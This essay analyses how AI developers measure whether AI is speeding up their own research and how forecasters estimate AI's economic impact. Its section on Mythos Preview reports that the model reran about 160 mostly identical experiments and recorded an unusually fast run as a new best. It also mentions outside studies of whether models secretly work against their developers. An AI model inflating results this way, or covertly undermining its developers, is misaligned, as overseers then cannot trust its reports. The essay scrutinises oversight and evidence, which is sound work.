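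Another criticism is that companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that no outside organisation had evaluated. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

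At a minimum, Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer to examine a risk report if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that none has, this rule does not require anyone outside the company to check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, can still request a review, and METR did study Anthropic's pace of progress in November 2026.

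OpenAI has also begun to involve outsiders. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. This work is valuable, but none of the four has been asked to judge whether research has become five times as fast.

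Outsiders therefore still depend largely on what OpenAI tells them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying in September that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether progress is now twice or four times as fast as in 2024.

Companies may also have reasons not to admit that they have crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic itself used this argument to justify its new policy. Under the old rules, crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

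Anthropic now has less to lose by honestly declaring that a model has crossed the threshold, but the declaration also achieves less. The company must still pursue goals such as ambitious security research and comprehensive records of its AI development. It commits to delaying its models only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risks are under control. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy as an improvement on balance, because they prefer honest commitments to ones a company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

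Even an imprecise threshold has some value. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months and discuss whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds. To do that, it has to collect data on its own pace of progress and give reasons that critics can examine. Without a threshold, it could describe any amount of acceleration as normal.

Choosing the multiple involves a trade-off between early warning and certainty. Suppose the estimate of the past rate could be 40% too high or too low. If the rate of progress has doubled, the measured ratio of the current rate to the past rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.3, so a company could miss the acceleration in good faith. If progress is five times as fast, the measured ratio would be at least 3.6, which is too high to mistake for the usual rate, but there would be much less time left to respond.

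A company could use both kinds of threshold. An apparent doubling, even if the evidence were uncertain, could trigger an outside review and stronger security, while a larger and clearer acceleration could require a halt. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

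## Testing whether progress has doubled

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had crossed the company's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The model's *System Card* (2026), the developer's account of its abilities and risks, contains Anthropic's first attempt to measure this. By that measurement, the company's progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3. Anthropic still concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

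Anthropic first checks whether its models are improving faster than before, and asks whether AI is the cause only if they are. It treats a steady pace as good evidence that AI has not accelerated progress. Under the policy in force in April, however, the threshold could be crossed while the pace stayed steady, if AI was making up for other sources of progress that had weakened. Anthropic closed this gap in July by adding the comparison with past progress.

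### An index built mostly from private tests

Anthropic copied Epoch AI's method for putting models and benchmarks on one scale and added its own test results. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. A model that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning counts as two models. Anthropic calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. Few models and benchmarks connect the private results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's. This limitation matters less when Anthropic compares one Claude model with another, because it has run many of the same internal tests on both.

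The choice of tests matters more. Anthropic used the benchmarks that its staff regularly track, and admits that another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Staff may also improve their models fastest on the tests they track. Ramez Naam, with help from Claude, converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive jump. But his conversion may contain mistakes, since his value for at least one older model doesn't match the public one.

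Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is very uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method probably underestimates the uncertainty. If the score were a simple average, it would vary only about half as much across random 80% samples as across entirely new sets of benchmarks.

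### One jump and several slope ratios

To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes each model's highest score across its settings and keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones. It chooses one of these models as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. It does this three times, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint in turn.

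Whether the slope has doubled depends on where the break is placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86, or just under double. With the break at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3.

To see why the answers differ so much, suppose all earlier models lie exactly on a line that rises 14 points a year, and a new model scores 6 points above it. The later line runs from the breakpoint to the new model.

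| Time from breakpoint to new model | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 32 | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 23 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 20 | 1.4 |

The new model is equally good in every row. The ratio falls only because the same six extra points are spread over a longer period. A company could avoid crossing a threshold of two by choosing an earlier breakpoint.

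Reporting how far the new model is above the old trend is clearer and doesn't require a breakpoint after the trend ends. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight models that had advanced its frontier up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend.

Counting only models that set a new record also introduces a bias. Measurement error that raises a model's score makes the model more likely to enter the fit, while error that lowers its score may keep it out. Models that come out after a large jump but score on the old trend set no record, so they are left out too and don't reduce the slope ratio.

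### Whether every new model looks like a break

A new model could seem to break the trend just because it is new. Its score depends heavily on the newest benchmarks, whose difficulty the method probably overestimates at first. A model that does well on them would look more capable than it is until other models have scores on the same benchmarks.

Suppose this error adds four points to every new model's score and then disappears within a few months. On today's chart, only the newest model would be above the line, because the older scores would have been corrected. But each older model would also have looked like a break when it came out. A new model six points above the line would be only two points further above it than new models usually are.

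To test for this, Anthropic recalculated the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. This is a good check, but Anthropic doesn't report the result, so readers can't tell how unusual Mythos Preview's jump would have looked next to earlier models on their own release dates. Anthropic says the slope ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models, but in its conclusion it says the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method.

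### Whether AI caused the jump

Even if progress did jump, AI may not be the cause. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. The company calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details would reveal research secrets, though it gave external reviewers more information.

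The interviews concern particular advances, but AI may speed up every part of the research a little. A researcher might have an important idea without AI's help and still test it sooner because AI wrote the code for the experiments. Outsiders have suggested another cause unrelated to AI assistance. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining. A larger training run would explain a single large jump, but it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed without Anthropic's private evidence.

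The company's February risk report, which covered earlier models, had a similar problem. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented there. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but METR still thought the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

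Anthropic also argues that the jump can't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research, because any AI help in building it came from earlier models. This is a good reason not to attribute the acceleration to Mythos Preview, but earlier models could still have caused it. If they had doubled the pace, the danger the policy is meant to detect would already have begun. For the same reason, this kind of test will always detect an acceleration late, after the responsible model has been in use for some time.

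Staff reported several large discoveries by Mythos Preview in its first weeks of use. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is useful evidence against a sudden takeover of research by AI. But Anthropic acknowledges that it examined only claims of success, so it could have missed unnoticed or unreported contributions.

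For its overall verdict, Anthropic relied most on its staff's daily experience that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One of the company's examples shows that the number of experiments a model runs can overstate how much it contributes. After it finished optimizing a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded an unusually fast run as a new best result.

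### From staff productivity to progress

The system card reports a survey of technical staff on how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with having no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computation to test promising ideas at scale. The company thought productivity would have to rise roughly fortyfold to double progress on its own.

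Greenblatt instead estimated that speeding up the staff's work fourfold would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Both estimates are below two, but they can imply very different distances from the threshold, depending on how productivity translates into progress.

One simple assumption is that each doubling of productivity multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor. If productivity rises by a factor of P, progress then speeds up by a factor of P^a, for some constant a. This constant is about 0.4 on Greenblatt's figures and about 0.19 on Anthropic's fortyfold estimate. Another assumption is that a fixed share s of the time needed for progress, such as waiting for experiments, does not shrink at all. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P), and s is 43% on Greenblatt's figures and 49% on Anthropic's.

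| | Same factor for each doubling | Fixed waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: faster progress from a fourfold gain | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Greenblatt: faster progress from a fourfold gain | 1.75 times | 1.75 times |
| Anthropic: gain needed to double progress | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Greenblatt: gain needed to double progress | 5.6-fold | 8-fold |

If waiting time is the main limit, Anthropic and Greenblatt nearly agree about the present. They still disagree by a factor of five about how much more productive staff would have to become to cross the threshold. Another doubling would be enough on Greenblatt's figures but would fall far short on Anthropic's. The estimate of how computation limits research therefore matters more than the fourfold survey result, but Anthropic has not published the calculation behind that estimate.

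The survey result is also weak. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, it came from an informal Slack poll that 130 people chose to answer. They picked from a list of options, and the question gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which may have influenced them. METR later suspected that the answers were too high but did not try to estimate the true figure. If the real gain was only twofold, Greenblatt's figures imply that progress was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as without AI.

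Even if the staff's fourfold estimate is correct, it could not explain the jump by itself, because they were comparing Mythos Preview with no AI and had already used earlier Claude models for years. To steepen the trend, Mythos Preview's predecessors would have had to raise productivity much more than the models before them did. Repeating the survey question for every new model, with a fixed description of unaided work, could show how the gain is changing.

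### The models that came after Mythos Preview

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, which is within the usual error. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview did not speed up research. Staff had been using an early version of it since 24 February, only about seven weeks before Opus 4.7's release. Opus 4.7 is also apparently from a smaller line of models than Mythos Preview, so it would probably have scored lower even if the whole company was progressing faster. When Anthropic (2026) released Opus 4.8 in May, it again judged that the model did not surpass Mythos Preview.

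Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports a score of 162.1, making Opus 5 the first Opus model above the old trend. The score was close to that of Mythos 5, from June, and Anthropic saw no sign of a further change in slope. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic gives the score under the name Mythos 5.1.

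| Model | July edition of the index | September edition | Compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | not given | not given | on it |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.46 | above it |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.73 | above it |
| Mythos 5.1 | not yet released | 161.98 | above it by a similar margin |

Between the July and September editions, Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points and Opus 5's by 1.4, as one would expect if new models tend to score too high at first. Comparing Opus 5's July score with Mythos 5.1's September score would therefore suggest that Anthropic's best model had become slightly worse, although Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1.25 points in the September edition. The two drops are about a quarter to a third as large as Mythos Preview's original lead over the trend. They are only two cases, and the trend line may have moved too, but they make Anthropic's missing result for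 past release dates more important.

From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the score rose by 2.5 points in under three months, or about 11 points a year, slightly slower than the old trend. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". Later models have stayed above the old trend line, but the gap has not grown much.

This is evidence against the simplest version of runaway acceleration, in which Mythos Preview began lasting, much faster growth, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If progress had continued at twice the old rate for the almost five months from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, the lead over the old trend would have grown by about 5.5 points. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 reaches 7 points above its estimate, so that score alone doesn't exclude a doubling. A tripling would have added about 11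 points, which fits the data much less well. The scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 also point to steady growth, but all three models took many of the same tests, so their errors may have a common cause.

The cause of a single jump followed by the old slope isn't clear from the scores either. This pattern would appear if a larger training run had raised every later model's score by the same amount, or if AI had made one round of research much faster and researchers had then found the next round harder. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how much computation and human research went into each model.

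The published scores also leave out some of Anthropic's strongest systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than its best Mythos model. Mythos 5.1 is not that model. In the analysis described earlier, thezvi thought the scores of unreleased models ruled out a single jump. If thezvi is right, the index of released models may be steady partly because Anthropic has held back the models that would bend it upward again.

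An overall index can also miss an acceleration in the abilities that matter most for AI research. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a small version of a competition to train a language model quickly. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that the result was consistent with an above-trend increase in specific research abilities, although Anthropic may have trained the model on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, which require more judgement. A feedback loop could start with rapid gains in a few research skills, long before the average over dozens of benchmarks rises unusually fast.

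The index also doesn't count price or speed. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, describes Anthropic's pitch that Opus 5 is at least as good as Fable 5 on many practical tasks, but faster and half the price. The two models score about equally on an index of ability, but researchers can run twice as many copies of Opus 5 on the same budget. If they use those copies well, a model that is exactly on the trend could still speed up research.

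### More automation without faster progress

Other measurements describe how much of the research AI does, but the threshold concerns the rate of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, citing the company's August risk report, that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems. In September, Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research that Claude leads.

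Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI then does the work that took up 80 of those hours. If AI needs as long as people did, the project still takes 100 hours. If it needs half as long, the project takes 60 hours and goes 1.7 times as fast. If it needs no time at all, the project goes five times as fast. The share of automated work is 80% in each case.

The amount of output can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff had reported a roughly fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic estimated a less than twofold gain in overall progress. Each number is smaller than the one before because extra code isn't always useful, and useful code speeds up only part of the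 research.

A permanently faster pace is also different from a pace that keeps increasing. If AI doubles the speed of research once, models improve twice as fast from then on. A runaway feedback loop would require each better model to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next improvement.

Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster, but each improvement of the same size requires 30% more research than the last. Each improvement then takes about 8% longer than the one before. After ten models, research is about six times as fast, yet the next improvement takes more than twice as long as the first did. If each model instead makes research 30% faster and each improvement requires 20% more research, each improvement takes about 8% less time, and after ten models the next one takes less than half as long as the first. A steady rise in automation is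 compatible with both outcomes.

Anthropic may currently be somewhere between these two cases. In September, Anthropic wrote that AI use had been a key factor in maintaining its pace of progress, but that it saw no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that pace. The August risk report described early signs of acceleration and said that research was significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast. These statements can all be true if research has become harder at about the same rate as AI has become more helpful. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data is consistent with this explanation, since AI's success on real research tasks at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than benchmark trends would predict.

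### Measuring against a pace nobody can observe

To attribute an acceleration to AI, a company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. When AI tools did little, the company could use its recent pace as an estimate. That estimate gets worse each year because AI contributes to more of the period used as the baseline.

Suppose that AI made the company's research 1.2 times as fast during the baseline period and now makes it twice as fast. Its progress is now double what it would be without AI, but only 1.67 times as fast as in the baseline period. To correct for this, the company would need to know how much AI helped in the earlier period, when hardly anyone was measuring it. METR's November study of Anthropic limits the problem by ending its baseline in October 2025, but Anthropic's researchers were already using AI by then.

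Comparing companies wouldn't solve the problem either. Every leading developer uses AI to build its models, and many can also use models released by others, so none is an example of progress without AI. A developer that avoided these tools today would probably also have less money, fewer chips or different aims, so its slower progress wouldn't show what Anthropic would have achieved without Claude.

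A company could instead run an experiment, randomly assigning some projects to teams that aren't allowed to use AI. This would give better evidence than asking people how much faster they think AI makes them. But most projects are only a small part of a new model, so the company would still have to work out how much speeding up individual projects speeds up the model's development overall. The teams without AI would also benefit from software and ideas that AI had helped others produce, so the experiment would underestimate how much AI helps. And the more useful AI becomes, the more research the company gives up by running the experiment.

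## Comparing AI's effects on the economy and society with past changes

Forecasters often use the past to estimate how AI could affect jobs, incomes and daily life. Some start from the savings AI already offers businesses, and others from how much an earlier technology, such as electricity, changed society. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu started from the savings and estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years.

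### Pricing what AI can already do

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. When some tasks become cheaper, the theorem puts the gain in overall productivity at those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Erdil retraces the calculation:

1. Language models could speed up tasks that account for about 20% of US wages.
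2. Only about 23% of such tasks are worth automating, which leaves 4.6% (0.20 × 0.23).
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by about 30%. Labour makes up about half of their total cost, so the total falls by 15%.
4. The gain is 4.6% × 15%, or about 0.7%.

Erdil's own figure is 0.8%, because he counts how much more the same money buys after a 15% saving, which is 17.6% more (1/0.85 ≈ 1.176). Either way the gain is small, since an economy that grows 2% a year adds 0.7% in about four months.

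The 20% comes from research on "exposure". *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains that human raters and GPT-4 judged whether AI could halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. The figure therefore describes what seemed technically possible at the time of GPT-4. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision and may be too low for language models, because a company can often give a general model a new task without building a new system.

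Erdil finds Acemoglu's result reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better". But he objects that the calculation leaves out the value of tasks AI cannot do yet. Changing one number in the calculation at a time shows how much this omission affects the result.

| Assumption | Share of tasks affected | Cost saving on them | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% |
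| AI does all the labour in these tasks for free | 4.6% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Every exposed task is worth automating | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| AI can do 60% of all tasks, and all of these are worth automating | 60% | 15% | 9% |

Hulten's theorem works best for small changes, so the estimates of larger gains are rough. AI cannot save more than a task costs, so doing the same 4.6% of tasks better cannot produce a large gain. A large gain requires AI to take on many more tasks, which Erdil expects.

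Erdil has the better case for a ten-year forecast, because leaving out future abilities amounts to assuming they are worth nothing. A defender of Acemoglu could reply that nobody can estimate the value of abilities that don't exist yet. Researchers can check wages and cost savings, but the 60% in the table is invented. Erdil grants that starting from present abilities seems more grounded, but he expects more speculative methods to predict better. Acemoglu's figure is more useful as an estimate of what the AI of about 2023 would be worth if it gained no new abilities.

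*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to estimate the economic effect of future model improvements. It measures how much help larger models give with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, then extends the trend to get an average productivity boost of 175% over the decade. Multiplying this by a 19.9% share of tasks and a 57% labour share gives a gain of about 20%.

This is almost thirty times Acemoglu's result, but much of the difference comes from how the paper uses the formula. It leaves out the 23%, and including it would by itself reduce the gain to 4.6%. The paper also treats a 175% increase in productivity as a 175% cost saving, but if a worker produces 2.75 times as much in an hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by 64%. With the cost saving corrected, the gain is about 7% if every exposed task is worth automating and 1.7% if only 23% are. The paper also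 keeps the list of tasks fixed, so it counts better performance on tasks AI can already help with but still leaves out the new abilities that Erdil has in mind.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic impact but leaves out the most important channels. For example, his formula counts the time AI saves a chemist but not the value of a drug that nobody would have found without it. Such discoveries are even harder to price than new abilities, because their value depends on what people discover.

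### Electricity, agriculture and the industrial revolution as units

A forecaster can avoid using prices by naming an earlier change of similar importance. Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016, uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions in this way. It specifies how large the change must be but not how fast. The industrial revolution took generations, and people would experience a change of the same size very differently if it happened within ten years.

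The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" would reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by the end of 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The levels in the question run from 5, for a successful product such as a leading brand of windshield wipers, to 10, for an event like the rise of humans. The institute first asked the question in summer 2025 and repeated it in spring 2026.

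| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Chance of level 8, 2026 | Chance of level 9, 2026 | Chance of level 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

The averages include only people who answered both times. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. In 2025 the superforecasters most often chose level 7, a "technology of the decade", as the most likely outcome, but nine months later they most often chose level 8, a "technology of the century" like electricity.

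The 2025 version gave the industrial revolution as an example of level 9, so levels 9 and 10 together roughly correspond to Karnofsky's definition. Experts gave these levels a combined chance of 32% in 2025 and 35% in 2026.

The experts' average level, 8.06, is close to electricity's, but the impact they expect could be much larger because the scale is roughly logarithmic. Suppose each level means ten times the impact of the one below. A 35% chance of level 8, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10 then give an expected impact about 14 times that of electricity, with four fifths of it coming from the 11% chance. The institute doesn't specify a factor of ten, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure one. Still, two people could agree on the average level and disagree greatly about the expected impact.

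The question also covers AI's impact only up to 2040, whereas people rank electricity at level 8 because they know what it did over more than a century. A respondent who thinks AI will eventually matter as much as agriculture, but will have had little effect by 2040, could reasonably choose a low level.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, because the number and ability of AI researchers could grow much faster than the human scientific workforce. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. At ten times the pace, those six and a half years would shrink to about eight months, leaving governments very little time to decide what to do about the discovery.

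A century of technological progress does not necessarily bring a century of economic growth. At 2% a year, incomes grow about sevenfold in a hundred years. To grow that much in ten years, they would have to rise 22% a year, and people would have to build and use new inventions almost as fast as AI produced them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this would happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, because people and institutions change slowly and mistakes have serious consequences in fields such as medicine. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor. Productivity rose substantially only after owners redesigned whole factories around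 electric power, which took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as a "normal" technology, so someone can accept their argument and still expect AI to be one of the century's most important technologies. They disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly about whether people will still limit how quickly a new technology is put to use. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, so the owner had to. An AI system that can do a manager's or an engineer's job might help reorganise a company around itself, although it would still need regulators' permission and customers' trust. The history of electricity is good evidence about technologies that people must put to use themselves, but weaker evidence about one that might do part of that work.

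Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest stage in centuries of automation, from threshing grain to spot-welding. This gives them more history to work with than a single invention would. But they had to use ChatGPT to estimate how fast past automation proceeded, and they call this the key "weak link" in their results so far.

### What the statistics leave out

A forecaster who wants to extrapolate from AI's effects so far has to know what they are, whichever past change serves as the unit. Economic statistics are a poor source, partly because they count what people pay. Suppose a family pays a translator $100 to translate some letters and later uses a free chatbot instead. The family gets the same translation and keeps the $100, but measured output falls by $100. Output recovers if the family spends the money on something else and the translator finds other work, but the statistics still leave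 out the free translation. Free tools used by businesses are less of a problem, because the statistics do count any additional goods the businesses sell.

The statistics also can't show what would have happened without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow 2% from January 2025 to the end of 2030, while a recent linear trend would give 6.8%. The institute asked only how many jobs there would be, not how much AI would change that number, and a recession would lower it too, so the difference isn't a measure of AI's effect.

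Another approach is to ask managers. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which executives of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered questions about their own companies. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025. AI had raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29%.

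The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the reported effect on sales over the last three years. The two questions may not measure quite the same thing, but the executives clearly did not expect the next three years to resemble the last three. The average depends on a minority with high expectations, since 60% expected no effect. The 1.4% is also twice the gain Acemoglu estimated for a whole decade, although the economy may gain less than the firms do, because one firm's extra sales may come at a rival's expense.

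### A survey question that changed

Adoption should be easier to measure than productivity, but the main US series has a break. From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by autumn 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share jumped to 17%, because firms could now include AI for marketing, administration and finance.

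The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives rates of AI use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The rate then reached about 22% in July. Joining the two series gives sixfold growth in adoption, from 3.7% to 22%, in under three years. Measured separately, adoption grew about 2.7-fold under the old survey question and 1.2-fold under the new one, from 18% to 22%, which multiply to only 3.3-fold.

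Even this multiplication assumes that the uses covered only by the new question grew as fast as the uses in production. The St. Louis Fed's comparison with Europe shows how unreliable such a conversion can be. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying this ratio to the 7% of US firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025 gives an estimate of 34% using it for any purpose. Only half that many reported any use in response to the new question. The European survey's longer list of AI technologies may explain part of the gap, since it reminds firms of uses they might otherwise forget.

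The pace of adoption is just as hard to compare across the break. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that the share of firms using AI grew by 68%, or about four percentage points, in the year to September 2025. The rise from 18% to 22% took eight months, equivalent to 35% or six points a year. Adoption therefore slowed in percentage terms but sped up in percentage points, and the change of wording makes both conclusions doubtful.

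Some readers drew conclusions from the old series just as the bureau was replacing it. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted adoption rate had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and it called demand "surprisingly flimsy". It also cited other evidence, including a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. But using the broader question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the employment-weighted rate at 32% for November 2025 to January 2026, almost three times Mint's estimate.

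### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

In software, researchers can follow AI's effect from writing code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared what the two did next. The tools were autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

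| Measure | Level with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (new versions for users) | 1.3 times |

AI raised the number of code commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch.

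Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but people did not spend more time overall on newly launched apps, judging from ratings and downloads in the first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The same thing seems to have happened with books. The researchers cite work finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

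These results may understate AI's effect, because they leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. They could also overstate it if developers adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers found no sign of this when they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. In an earlier randomised trial, from 2025, AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, while other earlier research found gains of 35–40%.

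The main difficulty for forecasters is that the relation between coding and releases changed as the tools improved. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so releases grew 28% as much as commits. With all three tools, releases grew only 17% as much. A forecaster who used the autocomplete results to predict the effect of agents would have expected releases to rise by 50%, but they rose by 30%.

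Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Suppose a finished program depends equally on code and human review, with that elasticity. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. But if AI also doubled the amount of code each person could review, the maximum output would double. Better coding tools may therefore add less and less to output for years, then have a sudden large effect once AI can do the review.

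### What would have to stay the same

The past relation between AI's capabilities and its economic effects will hold only if several other factors stay constant. In simplified form, the gain in total output equals the share of work done with AI, multiplied by the gain on that work, multiplied by the share of that gain that remains after later bottlenecks. Suppose AI assists with 4% of working hours and raises output in those hours by 30%, and half of that gain remains. Total output then rises by 0.6%. If AI later assists with 18% of hours and raises output in them by 60%, but only a third of the gain remains, total output rises by 3.6%, six times as much as before, although the gain per assisted hour has only doubled.

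The shares of 4% and 18% are close to real figures. Generative AI assisted with about 4.1% of US working hours in November 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected 18% in 2030. A quarter of the experts expected 9% or less, and a quarter expected 30% or more. When they answered, they saw a baseline of only 2%, from an earlier draft of the research that produced the 4.1% figure. They may therefore have had ninefold growth in mind, whereas growth from 4.1% to 18% is a little over fourfold. Nobody knows what they would have forecast from the higher baseline.

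The share of firms using AI has not been constant, but it cannot keep multiplying either. A share that rises from 5% to 20% quadruples, and from 20% it can at most grow fivefold. After that, growth has to come from heavier use. There seems to be plenty of room for this, since the executives in the four-country survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it. AI use is much further along in software. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and used it to estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States.

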